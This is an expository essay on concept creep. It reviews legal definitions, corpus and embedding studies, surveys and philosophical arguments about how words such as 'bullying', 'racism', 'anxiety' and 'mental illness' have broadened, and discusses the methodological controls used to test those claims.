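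In the United States, the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974 used the term "child abuse and neglect" to cover physical or mental injury, sexual abuse and negligent treatment of a child by someone responsible for the child's welfare. The meaning of "abuse" widened partly by coming to include neglect, which already had its own name and place in law.

The word "abuse" came to cover relationships between adults, so the victim no longer had to be a child. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 defines domestic abuse for England and Wales as abusive behaviour between people aged sixteen or over who are "personally connected", such as partners, former partners or relatives. It includes physical and sexual abuse, threats, controlling or coercive behaviour, economic abuse, and psychological or emotional abuse. A single incident is enough. A child who sees, hears or experiences the effects of the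 abuse also counts as a victim if related to the abuser or the person abused.

If a man takes his wife's wages and gives her an allowance too small for her to visit her friends, his conduct probably counts as economic abuse under the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, even if he never hits or threatens her. The Act defines economic abuse as behaviour that has a substantial adverse effect on someone's ability to obtain or use money, goods or services. His conduct would not count as abuse if the term covered only the physical or sexual abuse of children.

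The Act did not make everything within this definition a crime. The Serious Crime Act 2015 had already created a narrower offence, which covers controlling or coercive behaviour only if it is repeated or continuous and has a serious effect on the victim. Repetition can make such behaviour serious. Demanding to read a partner's messages once is intrusive, but demanding it every day for years can leave the partner afraid to write to anyone. Dropping repetition from the definition of bullying lets in milder cases. The offence of coercive control also brings in acts that may each be mild, but it uses repetition to pick out the serious cases.

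These laws may have helped widen the everyday meaning of the word, because they give police officers, social workers and journalists a reason to use it in its wider legal sense.

### Which words broadened in print

People do not usually consult a definition before they use a word, so Vylomova and Haslam looked for the same changes in ordinary writing, extending the 2019 study by Vylomova and colleagues. They used the psychology abstracts and the general American corpus described earlier, both from 1970 to 2017. They also trained separate embeddings for each decade from the 1980s, so that the list of numbers representing "bullying" could differ between the 1990s and the 2010s. They again measured a word's breadth by the average similarity of the sentences containing it.

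| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American texts |
|---|---|---|
| addiction | broadened gradually from the 1970s | broadened slightly after the 1990s |
| bullying | broadened from the 1990s to the 2000s, then narrowed | changed little |
| harassment | broadened sharply from the 1980s to the 1990s, then levelled off | changed little at first, then broadened in the 2000s |
| prejudice | narrowed in the 2010s | continued to broaden |
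| trauma | broadened only slightly | broadened somewhat |

The researchers published the breadth scores as smoothed curves without a table of values, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. The sharp change in "harassment" may be partly due to how few sentences from the 1980s contained the word. The results supported those of the 2019 study, and the changes were clearer in psychology than in general writing. For most of the words, the largest decade-to-decade change in embeddings came between the 1980s and the 1990s.

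In psychology texts, "bullying" became more closely associated with "workplace", and even faster with "cyber", while its association with "school" and "child" grew more slowly. In general texts, it became more closely associated with "abuse" and less with "aggression". "Harassment" also became more closely associated with "online" and "cyber" in psychology, but in general texts it was associated with words such as "allegation", "lawsuit" and "misconduct", which suggests that many Americans encountered the word mainly in reports of legal disputes.

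However, "cyberbullying" appears in these lists among the closest neighbours of "bullying" for the 1990s, when psychologists can hardly have used the word. This is probably because the researchers first trained embeddings on all the years together and then used them as the starting point for each decade, so later usage may have left traces in the earlier lists. That would make the decades look more alike than they were, and the study may therefore understate how much the words changed.

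Psychologists may still have accepted a wide definition of "bullying" when the measured meaning of the word narrowed in the 2010s. If many of them were writing about cyberbullying in similar terms, their sentences would have become more alike without any return to Olweus's criteria. The measure also misses most of the changes in the definitions, because a sentence about a boy attacked once in a playground looks much like one about a boy attacked every week. Vylomova and Haslam acknowledge that their methods capture new settings better than milder cases, which they could only infer, for example from the growing closeness of "prejudice" to "microinsult". They did not test "abuse", so their study does not show how far that word widened in print.

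### How far people differ at a single date

In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, Melanie McGrath and Nick Haslam measured how broadly different people define harm, differences that definitions and corpora from a given decade can obscure. They wrote 66 short descriptions of situations, sampling the ways in which the concepts of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma had widened, and kept the 40 that worked best, ten for each concept. Participants rated how far they agreed that each situation was an example of the concept, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Higher ratings indicated broader concepts.

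In one of the bullying items, a saleswoman called Arlene works with people who like to play practical jokes on one another. She finds the jokes embarrassing and has asked her colleagues to stop, but they still sometimes prank her. The pranks are repeated, but it is unclear whether anyone means to hurt her or has more power than she does. One of the trauma items describes a fifteen-year-old who struggles to make friends after his family moves for his father's job.

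The researchers developed the scale with 350 American online workers, then tested it on another 301, aged 19 to 74, and on 339 psychology undergraduates, most of whom described themselves as Asian or Anglo-Australian. The second American group averaged 4.13, with a standard deviation of 0.59. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of that group scored between 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, and 4.7. Someone at the lower end of that range was undecided on average about whether these borderline cases counted, while someone at the upper end mostly agreed that they did.

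People with a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of the other three harms. A general habit of using categories loosely did not fully explain this. McGrath and Haslam also asked questions such as whether chess is a sport or yeast is an animal. Among the American workers, people who said yes more often had slightly broader harm concepts (a correlation of 0.22), but among the students they had slightly narrower ones (−0.12).

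Political views were more strongly related to the breadth of people's harm concepts than most other traits were. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Liberal views correlated with broader harm concepts at 0.40 among the American workers, accounting for about 16% of the variation in breadth, and at 0.16 among the students. The researchers measured empathy only among the students. Concern for others correlated with breadth at 0.21, but skill at seeing things from another person's point of view did not (0.01). Proneness to negative emotions correlated with breadth at 0.20. Women had somewhat broader concepts than men in both groups.

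Liberals may have broad concepts only of the harms they care about. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* asked people about politically charged topics, including terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility, and found evidence, with some exceptions, that ideology affects the breadth of concepts on both sides. The Harm Concept Breadth Scale covers only four concepts, so its results do not show that conservatives have narrow concepts in general.

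McGrath and Haslam had expected older people to keep the narrower concepts they grew up with, but age had no clear effect. The correlation was only −0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. They point out that 65-year-olds who do paid tasks online may be unlike other people their age, so a more representative sample might give a different result. They also suggest that people may update their concepts as the culture changes. If so, asking today's seventy-year-olds to judge the corridor incident would not show how they would have judged it in 1975.

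### When the word's moral weight changes too

Calling someone a bully condemns them and may get them fired. The words "abuse" and "trauma" carry similar weight, which gives people a reason to widen them. Baes and colleagues list "opprobrium entrepreneurs" among the proposed causes of concept creep. This is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for people who deliberately stretch a concept of wrongdoing to cover conduct they want others to condemn.

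Stretching a strong word can also weaken it. Vylomova and Haslam compare vertical creep with what linguists call hyperbole, in which overstatement wears a word down. "Astonish" goes back to a Latin verb for striking with thunder, and now means only to surprise greatly. Dakin and colleagues tested whether harm concepts lose force in this way in *Broadened concepts of harm appear less serious* (2023). Xiao and colleagues summarise the experimental evidence as showing that a broadened concept of trauma can lead people to judge trauma as less severe and less important to society. Experiments can show that broadening can have this effect, but not that the public has come to take trauma less seriously over the past fifty years, when campaigns, news coverage and new laws may have pushed the other way.

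A simple example shows why the effect is plausible. Suppose people rate the seriousness of an act from 0 to 10, and in 1975 "bullying" covers ten cases of repeated beating, each rated 9. By 2015 it also covers ten one-off jokes, each rated 3. Nobody has changed their mind about any case, but the average seriousness of bullying has fallen from 9 to 6. Someone who hears only that a child "was bullied", and assumes an average case, will underrate a beating or overrate a joke by 3 points.

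A listener may instead go on treating the word as a 9 and so overrate the joke by 6. Some evidence suggests that people with broad concepts judge harshly. Haslam and his co-authors describe a study in which people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to see the woman in a case of workplace sexism as harmed and deserving compensation, and the men responsible as acting deliberately and deserving punishment. McGrath and Haslam report that a measure of this breadth predicted such judgments better than the participants' politics or gender did. These are differences between people, so the study does not show that widening someone's concept would make them harsher. People who already take sexism seriously may be readier to see it.

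The results about trauma and sexism are compatible, because a broad concept may lower the seriousness that people attach to a word in general while raising the seriousness they attach to a mild case once the word applies to it. Either way, a judgment that people made about the old cases may not suit the new ones. For example, a firm might have decided in 1990 to dismiss anyone guilty of bullying, with months of intimidation in mind. If it adopted the Acas description in 2014 and kept the same penalty, an employee could lose their job over one insulting remark, although nobody ever decided that a single remark deserved dismissal. If this made managers reluctant to dismiss anyone for bullying, an employee who had suffered months of intimidation would lose protection that the old rule gave them.

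The same mismatch could arise in a value model that learned which acts count as bullying from recent labels and how bad bullying is from older texts. It would rate the joke at the meeting as harshly as earlier writers judged repeated intimidation.

Domestic abuse law avoids part of this problem by using separate definitions for separate purposes. The wide 2021 definition helps determine whom local authorities in England must support with safe accommodation, where including a mild case does relatively little harm. To convict someone of coercive control, which carries up to five years in prison, prosecutors must still prove that the behaviour was repeated or continuous and had a serious effect.

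## Prejudice and racism as redefinition or discovery

In 2014, Volk and his co-authors proposed a definition of bullying that left out repetition. Psychologists who widened the concept of prejudice usually made an empirical claim as well, that ill feeling between groups had survived in forms that older questionnaires missed. If they were right, the concept may have stayed the same while people learned that it covers more than they had thought. Critics say instead that psychologists and activists began using the old name for something else, or that they stretched it deliberately.

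### From open hostility to unease

The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport defined ethnic prejudice in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) as antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalisation. An employer who turned away black applicants because he disliked black people and thought them lazy was a clear case. Researchers of the time measured prejudice by asking people whether they agreed with hostile statements about African Americans, Jews and other groups.

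Fewer people agreed with openly bigoted statements as the twentieth century went on. In the extracts from Haslam's 2016 paper that Haidt reprints, Haslam describes how psychologists then broadened their understanding of prejudice. In 1986 John McConahay distinguished "old-fashioned" racism, meaning open bigotry, from a subtler and more common "modern" racism. Modern racists deny that racism still exists and oppose affirmative action, the policy of favouring disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions, but do not voice hostility. David Sears and his colleagues described much the same outlook as symbolic racism. Haslam cites their 2000 paper, though Sears had worked on the idea since the 1970s. These measures could still distinguish between people once few would endorse the old statements, but they had an obvious weakness. Someone may oppose affirmative action because they think employers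 should ignore race altogether, and a questionnaire that scores this answer as racism counts a political opinion as prejudice.

John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner broadened the concept further with aversive prejudice, for which Haslam cites a 2004 paper. They applied the term to liberal-minded people who sincerely deny being prejudiced but feel fear or discomfort around people of other races. For example, such an interviewer might wish a black candidate well but still cut the conversation short. In 2002 they and Kerry Kawakami wrote about implicit prejudice, an unconscious link between a minority group and negative ideas. Since people cannot report an attitude they do not know they have, researchers measure it with tasks such as the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort faces and words with two keys, and researchers check whether they are faster when black faces share a key with unpleasant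 words than with pleasant ones.

In their 2007 work on microaggressions, Derald Wing Sue and colleagues shifted attention from the prejudiced person to the target. Microaggressions are small everyday slights, such as asking an Asian-looking man where he is really from. According to Haslam, the researchers treat the target's perception as clear evidence of prejudice, even if the remark is ambiguous and the speaker denies any ill will. He grants that targets may usually be right and that many denials are not credible, but thinks counting every perceived slight makes the concept subjective.

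By 2007, a person could be prejudiced, as psychologists used the term, without being hostile or aware of the prejudice, and on some accounts without having any state of mind that an observer could check. They had also extended the concept beyond racial and ethnic groups to cover groups defined by sexual orientation, religion, appearance, marital status and species. Haslam called each extension "arguably well justified".

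Haslam's idea that concepts spread because they attract attention fits prejudice less well than trauma. Vylomova and Haslam found that the word "prejudice" hardly became more common in psychology abstracts and became slightly rarer in general American texts.

### Racism as a belief and as an outcome

The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first example of "racism" dates from 1902. Kitsik cites the sociologists Robert Miles and Malcolm Brown, who say that after the Second World War people mainly used the word for the belief that some races are naturally superior to others. In *Black Power* (1967), the activist Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton introduced the term "institutional racism". They contrasted white terrorists bombing a black church in Birmingham, Alabama, with the hundreds of black babies who died in the same city each year from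 lack of food, shelter and medical care. They widened the word because deaths of the second kind were far more numerous. In the same year UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, issued a statement on race, which Miles later blamed for extending racism from beliefs to any action that helped to keep black people subordinate.

Suppose a firm with a nearly all-white workforce fills its vacancies by asking staff to recommend friends. Nobody there dislikes black people or thinks they are inferior, but few black people hear of the jobs. The firm is racist under a definition that Miles and Brown quote, which covers all processes that exclude a subordinate group "intentionally or otherwise", but not if racism is a belief in racial superiority.

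Miles attacked the wider usage in *Racism* (1989) as "conceptual inflation". Later critics have often said that "racist" at first described only people and their beliefs, and came to describe institutions in the 1960s. The philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Nat Hansen tested this claim in *Conceptual Inflation* (2026), using a corpus of more than 475 million words of American English. Among the clear uses of "racist" as an adjective before 1967, they found 21 about individuals and 20 about institutions. The earliest clear institutional use, about courts that tried black men for rape, dates from 1942, six years before the earliest clear use about a person.

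Forty-one examples is a small sample, and Liao and Hansen do not regard it as conclusive. The institutions that writers called racist included Hitler's laws, South Africa's apartheid policy and the US Army's quota system, all of which were designed to separate races or keep one of them down. The sample therefore counts against the claim that only individuals could be racist, but not against the claim that somebody had to intend the result. The example closest to a neutral rule is a literacy test for voters, mentioned in 1963, but Southern officials used such tests to stop black citizens from voting.

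### The case that the subject changed

Belief in racial superiority and racial disadvantage can each occur without the other. A bigot's beliefs may not affect who gets hired if his firm uses anonymous exams, while a firm with no bigots may still disadvantage some racial groups by hiring on friends' recommendations. The remedies differ too, since one might argue with a bigot or dismiss him, whereas the second firm only needs to advertise its jobs. On this reading, people who began to call both things racism were applying the name of one problem to a second.

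The philosopher Lawrence Blum worried in 2002 about how overuse affects the condemnation that the word "racist" carries. He thought people had begun to make this severe charge about almost anything that goes wrong between races. A manager who hears that her firm is racist may think someone has accused her of hatred, and defend herself instead of looking at how she recruits.

This reading assumes that speakers once agreed on what racism was. If they never did, nobody can show that they have since changed it. Blum wrote two years later that he no longer believed the word had a single meaning, and the philosopher Tommie Shelby wrote in 2014 that it no longer has a determinate meaning in everyday life. In an earlier study of billions of words from websites, Liao and Hansen found that the present meaning, at least, is broad. People write "slightly racist" far more often than "almost racist", much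 as they say "slightly wet", because any moisture makes a thing wet. They also rarely write that someone is racist "except" in some respect. A person can be healthy except for a cough, since health requires everything to be in order, but one kind of racism is apparently enough to make someone racist.

Someone who thinks the subject changed can accept all of this, because recent websites show only what the word means now. A loose concept can also change in meaning. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but its meaning would change if people began to apply it to anyone over five feet.

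It is less clear that such a change does much damage. Kitsik cites two philosophers of language who note that Spanish speakers use one word, *dedos*, for both fingers and toes without confusing them. English speakers can likewise say "institutional racism" or "openly racist" when the difference matters. If she is right, a qualifying word would clear up the manager's misunderstanding without narrowing the meaning of "racism".

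### The case that people discovered more of the same thing

Chemists once recognised acids by their sour taste and their effect on plant dyes. In the eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier thought that every acid contained oxygen, but Humphry Davy later showed that hydrochloric acid has none. Later chemists explained acidity by hydrogen ions and could then classify substances that nobody had tasted. Lavoisier was mistaken about acids, and it would be odd to say that he had been right about a different subject. Allport may have been mistaken about prejudice in the same way, if open dislike was only its most visible form.

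This reading is most convincing for aversive prejudice. If uneasy interviewers reject good black candidates just as hostile interviewers did, unease and hostility have similar effects, and a psychologist has grounds to class them together. Haslam gives a similar reason for extending the concept of addiction to gambling, which resembles drug addiction in its course, neurobiology and response to treatment. Allport had also noticed people who felt guilty about prejudices that persisted as feelings after the beliefs behind them had gone, so he would probably have recognised some of the cases that Dovidio and Gaertner described.

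But acids behave alike because of their chemistry, whatever anyone thinks of them, and the various forms of prejudice may have no such common basis. Hostility, unease, a quick association on a sorting task and a clumsy question could each have different causes, and psychologists still dispute how well scores on the Implicit Association Test predict behavior. The comparison fails completely for microaggressions if the target's perception decides what counts as one, because people can only discover something they could have been wrong about. Kitsik rejects this approach to the dispute over racism. She says that those who believe in facts about what is "really" racism offer hardly any guidance on how to find them and do not explain why speakers should follow them.

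One reply is that the things a wide concept of racism covers may belong together because they cause one another, even if they are different in kind. The philosopher César Cabezas argues that a wide concept leads researchers to study how hostile attitudes, hiring through friends and the belief that society is already colour-blind sustain one another. Researchers could find that they do not, so on this view the extent of racism is still something to discover.

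Even in chemistry, classification depends on purpose as well as facts. Since 1923 chemists have had two broad definitions of an acid, as a substance that gives up a proton and as one that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid only under the second definition. Chemists use whichever definition suits the reaction they are studying.

### The case that people widened the words on purpose

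Some philosophers think it is legitimate to choose a concept for a purpose. Sally Haslanger holds that besides asking what concept people have, one can ask which concept they should use, given the facts and their interests. Shelby takes this approach to racism and proposes setting the word's scope according to which racial ills most damage people's freedom, prospects and self-respect. Michael Hardimon argues that reserving the word for the worst wrongs of the past would leave it without critical force today.

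Kitsik explains how widening a word's meaning can shift attention and money. Words like "racism" can arouse fear or anger, which makes people notice a problem and act on it. Institutions may also have made commitments that use these words. If a university has publicly promised to tackle racism, and hiring through friends comes to count as racism, its head must spend time and money on recruitment or break the promise, even if the word stirs no emotion in them. The psychologist Mina Cikara suggests that calling less typical kinds of prejudice by that name may make it easier for institutions to fund support for the people who suffer them.

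Haidt is more suspicious of the motives involved. In a passage from The Atlantic, reprinted in NYU Stern's *Professor Jonathan Haidt's research on "concept creep" is highlighted*, he expects academics who are increasingly left-leaning and hostile to conservatives to shift their concepts through "motivated scholarship", in ways that help them and their allies condemn conservatives. The sociologist Frank Furedi blames a broader cultural trend, which no one needs to plan, that encourages people to see themselves as vulnerable and treats victims as almost sacred. He thinks concept creep makes this trend look legitimate. Sunstein's "opprobrium entrepreneurs" widen words deliberately, but he also considers that people may stretch a concept unintentionally when clear cases become rare, an effect that psychologists have tested in the laboratory.

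Accounts that blame a motive are weakest where they infer intention from effect. A wider word may help a cause even if nobody widened it for that reason, and Kitsik says she is describing what widening does, not why it happened. The psychologists who introduced the concepts of aversive and implicit prejudice had a scientific reason to do so, because people conceal their attitudes or are unaware of them. A profession's politics are a reason to check its findings carefully, but they do not show that any particular finding is false.

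Widening may also defeat its own purpose. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson warns that the word "racism" puts people on the defensive and shuts down discussion, and experiments by Dakin and colleagues suggest that mild examples can make a harm seem less serious. Kitsik answers that an institution's promises may still hold even if the word shocks people less. Hansen and Liao (2024), in *Measuring conceptual inflation*, compared speakers of different ages and found no evidence that "racist" has lost moral force.

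Some advocates supply the missing intention themselves. Miles and Brown summarise the reasoning of those who favour a wide concept as "*x* is what matters, therefore *x* is racism", and Shelby comes close to saying so openly. Anyone can revise a word to suit their interests, so the philosopher Marques (2020) asks in *Amelioration v. perversion* how to judge whether a revision is morally and politically legitimate. Haslanger's approach needs an answer, since Haidt's academics would also be choosing the concept that serves their interests.

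### Wide concepts on the political right

If concepts widened because left-wing academics found it useful, one might expect only people on the left to hold wide concepts. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Craig Harper, Harry Purser and Thom Baguley tested this on 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021. They chose three concepts that matter more to the left (prejudice, bullying and trauma) and three that matter more to the right (terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility). Participants rated how well many examples represented each concept on a scale from 0 to 100.

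Each side gave its own concepts higher ratings. With each point towards the conservative end of a political conviction scale, British participants' ratings were about 4 points higher on the right's concepts and about 5 points lower on the left's. In the American sample, both differences were more than 9 points. The researchers suggest that American politics may be more polarised, or that the concepts had shifted in the years between the surveys.

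The examples of terrorism included protesters occupying a national museum, forcing it to close for the day. American conservatives gave this and similar acts of protest a median rating of 61, while American liberals gave them 30. For examples of racism, liberals gave the higher rating, at 91 compared with 65 among conservatives.

There were exceptions on both sides. People with stronger liberal views gave political violence and attacks on military targets higher ratings as terrorism. British conservatives were more inclined than British liberals to count common misfortunes, such as dropping and smashing a phone, as trauma (medians of 48 and 35).

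These results are evidence against the idea that only the left has broad concepts, but they are weak evidence of creep. The researchers point out that surveys at a single date cannot show concepts expanding. A wide concept may even be the older one. American conservatives gave gay sex and similar examples a median rating of 59 as sexual deviance, and American liberals gave them 0. The conservatives were closer to the American Psychiatric Association's position before 1973, when it stopped classing homosexuality as a disorder, and the concept had narrowed among everyone else. Ratings of personal responsibility are also doubtful evidence, because people who disagree about whether the bankrupt are responsible for their troubles may mean the same thing by "responsible" and differ only about blame.

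### What evidence could decide between the readings

Suppose a careful English speaker of 1950 were told about the firm that hires through friends and shown figures on who hears of its jobs and who gets them. If she said that the firm was racist after all, and that she had been wrong to think racism required a racist person, her answer would favour discovery. If she accepted the figures but said that the arrangement was unfair and not what she called racism, her answer would favour the view that the word's meaning has changed. Neither answer would reveal much about whether anyone widened the word on purpose. Better evidence on that would be the reasons advocates gave, and whether they were equally willing to widen words when doing so embarrassed their own side.

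Researchers cannot ask past speakers whether they would have called a given case racist, so they use substitutes. One is the corpus of uses from before 1967, which leaves the question of intention open. Another is Hansen and Liao's comparison of age groups, which linguists call an apparent-time study. It treats older speakers as a record of how people used a word when they were young. Across three studies, Hansen and Liao found equivocal evidence that "racist" had come to cover slightly more cases, and they concluded that critics had exaggerated the charge of inflation.

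The technique will underestimate the change if older people have updated their usage, as McGrath and Haslam suspect. It also will not show why usage changed. A woman of eighty may have widened her use of "racist" because she learned how firms recruit, or because her grandchildren used the word that way, and only the first reason would support discovery. Researchers would learn more by finding people who do not now consider the case racist, giving them the facts and asking them again. Those who changed their answer could say whether they had been mistaken before or were now using the word differently.

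Little evidence of that kind seems to exist. Liao and Hansen count only one published reply that tests the critics' claims about the word's meaning, and it is their own study of websites. Most of the other replies argue about which concept people ought to adopt.

Alternatively, some steps may be discoveries and others redefinitions. Aversive prejudice is the best candidate for discovery, because Allport knew of similar cases and because experiments could refute the claim that unease leads to discrimination. Microaggressions look more like a redefinition wherever the target's perception decides whether one occurred. People who judged by the older standard were mistaken if the step was a discovery, but were answering a different question if it was a redefinition. This difference matters to anyone choosing the labels for a value model.

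The evidence that people widened a concept for a purpose is clearest for institutional racism. Ture and Hamilton wrote as political campaigners, and Shelby gives the fight against racial injustice as his reason for a wide definition. This evidence concerns the people who proposed the wider meaning. Those who adopted it later may have thought they were learning a fact about racism, or may have copied the people around them.

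## Mixed results for anxiety, depression and mental illness

The main disputes about "trauma" and "racism" are over why use of the word changed and by how much, but for "anxiety" and "depression", researchers wrongly predicted the direction of the change. Both words name ordinary feelings as well as disorders, and critics had long accused psychiatrists of confusing the two. Allan Horwitz and Jerome Wakefield argued in 2007 that psychiatry had turned everyday sadness into major depression, and in 2012 they made a similar case about anxiety. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association dropped a rule that had stopped clinicians from diagnosing depression in recently bereaved people. If the critics were right, the two words should have drifted towards milder cases, which Haslam calls vertical creep.

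### Anxiety and depression in print

Xiao and colleagues looked for this drift in psychology abstracts and general American texts from 1970 to 2018, using the severity index that Baes and others had applied to "trauma". To exclude the economic sense of "depression", they removed every text that mentioned the Great Depression. These texts made up 14.2% of the general texts containing "depression".

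They expected the index to fall, but it rose for both words in both corpora.

| Word and corpus | Occurrences | Standardised coefficient for year (95% interval) | Variation explained by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| anxiety, psychology | 47,324 | 0.86 (0.71 to 1.01) | 73% |
| depression, psychology | 52,010 | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.68) | 15% |
| anxiety, general | 7,959 | 0.38 (0.11 to 0.65) | 13% |
| depression, general | 7,878 | 0.60 (0.36 to 0.83) | 34% |

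The year explained only about 7% of the variation for "trauma" in psychology, so the evidence that "trauma" moved towards milder words is much weaker than the evidence that "anxiety" moved towards stronger ones.

The words near "anxiety" help explain the rise. In the 1970s psychologists most often wrote "anxiety" near "test", "state" and "measure", probably because many were studying fear of exams or using questionnaires. From the 1990s its two most common neighbours were "depression" and "disorder". The average neighbour scores 7.9 on the severity scale, while "depression" scores 11.8 and "disorder" 10.1. General texts changed in the same way but later. The most common word near "anxiety" was "feel" until the 1990s and "depression" after that.

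Xiao and her co-authors concluded that writers had increasingly treated anxiety and depression as illnesses, and that this was better described as pathologising than as vertical creep, though the two might go together. For example, a magazine in 1975 might describe a student who "felt some anxiety" before an exam, and in 2015 describe an equally nervous student as having "symptoms of an anxiety disorder". The second writer has applied a clinical label to a mild case, which is what Horwitz and Wakefield complained about, and this raises the severity index. The index would also rise if writers stopped discussing ordinary worry, so a rise doesn't show which of the two has happened.

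Some of the rise may also come from the two words appearing together. By the 2010s, each was the word found most often near the other in both corpora, and both score high. An abstract that mentions both words therefore raises the index for each, even if the study only gave healthy volunteers questionnaires about anxiety and depression.

Texts about the economic slump are a less serious problem. "War" was still the third most common neighbour of "depression" in general texts of the 1970s, so some of those writers probably meant the slump of the 1930s. But "war" is one of the most severe words on the scale, so these texts would have raised the early scores and made the later rise look smaller.

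The researchers also warned that the mix of texts might have changed, for example if clinical psychology took up a growing share of the abstracts. The words around "anxiety" would then have become more clinical, but so would the words around other terms. They did not measure a neutral word to check for this.

### What happened to "perception"

Baes and colleagues did include a neutral word in their 2024 study of "mental health" and "mental illness". They chose "perception", which they did not expect to show any special change. They used 793,942 psychology abstracts and about 501 million words of general American text from 1970 to 2016. The table shows the change in semantic breadth, the variety of a term's contexts, measured in five-year steps. It gives the standardised coefficient for year, with its 95% interval.

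| Term | Psychology abstracts | General texts |
|---|---|---|
| mental health | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.99) | −0.67 (−0.95 to −0.40) |
| mental illness | 0.83 (0.50 to 1.15) | −0.01 (−2.19 to 2.18) |
| perception | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.09) | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.54) |

In the last row of the psychology results, "perception" broadened as steadily as "mental illness" did, although it is not a harm concept and campaigners have no reason to stretch it. The other rows are therefore not clear evidence of horizontal creep. One explanation is that the abstracts became more varied. If psychologists took up more topics or wrote in more styles, sentences containing almost any word would differ more from one another, and the measure would rise without any change in what the word covers.

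A comparison word serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. Patients who take a placebo often improve too, so researchers credit the drug only with the extra improvement. Here the extra broadening is small or absent. Baes and her co-authors report a slope of 0.001 for "mental health", the same as for the neutral word "perception", and 0.002 for "mental illness". These figures are heavily rounded and the standard errors are 0.0003 or 0.0004, so it is uncertain whether even "mental illness" broadened faster than "perception".

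"Perception" may be a poor placebo, however. In the 1970s "visual" was among its ten most common neighbours in psychology, but "visual" later dropped off the list and "relationship" joined it. Psychologists may have started to use "perception" more for how people see one another and less for eyesight. That would be a real broadening, and subtracting it would hide some of the creep in the other terms. Baes and her co-authors suggest that future studies estimate the normal rate of change across the whole corpus, which would avoid relying on one word.

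In the psychology abstracts, the neutral word "perception" also changed on the other measures. It moved towards more emotionally arousing words (a coefficient of 0.59) and appeared more often with strengthening adjectives (0.60) and near a set of 17 medical words, including "disorder", "symptom" and "treatment". The year accounted for 72% of the variation in the use of medical words near "perception", and 78% for "mental health". Since perception is not an illness, psychology abstracts in general had probably become more clinical.

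The words around "perception" grew stronger in psychology abstracts, so some of the change in "anxiety" and "depression" there may have affected every word. This weakens the finding that the two terms took on a clinical frame in psychology. It weakens the finding for general texts less, because the trends for "perception" in those texts could have been due to chance. The decline for "trauma" becomes a little more convincing, because the words around it grew milder in the same psychology abstracts.

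The most surprising result in the table, the narrowing of "mental health" in general texts, rests on only five points because few general texts used the phrase before 1990. Although the interval in the table excludes zero, a conventional test on the same five points gives a p-value of 0.213, so a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about one time in five if there were no real trend. The broadening of "perception" in general texts has the same weakness, with a p-value of 0.076. For "mental illness", the interval is so wide that the phrase could have broadened or narrowed a great deal.

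### A corpus in which no meaning can change

A comparison word helps detect changes in the texts, but a method can also find change where there is none. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proposed a test for this. They took five-word sequences from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999, 10 million for each year, and grouped them by decade. For each word, they measured how far its embedding moved from one decade to the next. They then shuffled the sequences at random across the decades and measured again. Every shuffled "decade" contained text from the whole century, so no word's meaning could have changed from one to the next.

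The scores fell after shuffling but stayed significantly above zero. The researchers also used the shuffled corpus to test a proposed law that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. Word frequency and change score correlated at −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one, so the apparent law was largely a product of the method. *Word Embeddings* (2020) disputes how far this criticism reaches, arguing that averaging over several embedding models clearly separates the real corpus from the shuffled one.

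Word frequency matters for studies of concept creep because many harm words became much more common over the period. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that the similarity between two words' embeddings depended on how common the words were, even in randomly shuffled Wikipedia text. The 2019 and 2021 studies of "bullying", "addiction" and other harm words used this older kind of embedding, so a rise in use could have distorted their results. The 2024 study is less exposed to this problem because it compared whole sentences and capped the number drawn from each interval.

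To apply the test to "mental illness", a researcher would shuffle the dates of the sentences containing it, calculate the trend in breadth, and repeat this many times. If the real trend were steeper than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance would be unlikely to explain it. Baes and her co-authors recommended a shuffled control for future work but did not run one. The control should be feasible, since *Time-Out* (2019) describes shuffled versions of the two collections they built their general corpus from.

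Shuffling would not replace the comparison word, though. If psychology abstracts became more varied over time, shuffling would spread that variety evenly and remove the trend, just as it would if the meaning of "mental illness" had broadened. A trend that passed the shuffling test could therefore still come from a change in the abstracts.

The control also has a flaw, which *A Wind of Change* (2019) discusses. Suppose "depression" meant only an economic slump in one period and only an illness in the next. After shuffling, both periods contain a mixture of the two meanings, and some methods may respond to this mixture and find a change between periods that are now alike.

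### Varied contexts and wider concepts

Even a trend that passed both tests would show only that a term's contexts had become more varied, not that the term covered more cases. If sports reporters and novelists began writing about severe clinical depression, previously a subject mainly for doctors, the contexts of "depression" would become more varied, but the word would still apply to the same people.

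Conversely, the measure can show narrowing while a phrase comes to cover more people, and "mental health" may be an example. In general texts of the 1970s, its most common neighbours included "department", "center", "city" and "director", which suggests that writers were often naming public offices. By the 2010s they included "issue", "care" and "problem". Someone who writes that a colleague has "mental health issues" is using the phrase for a person's troubles, perhaps quite mild ones. If many writers did so, the phrase would cover more people, but the similarity of their sentences would make the measure show narrowing.

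Baes and her co-authors suggest following up the breadth score with models that detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Such a model could distinguish a word used for an office from the same word used for an illness, but it might not distinguish a severe illness from a mild one.

### The same patients under two editions of the manual

Fabiano and Haslam (2020) tested vertical creep more directly in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, a meta-analysis of 123 studies that compared diagnoses given to the same people under consecutive editions of the manual, from DSM-III (1980) to DSM-5 (2013).

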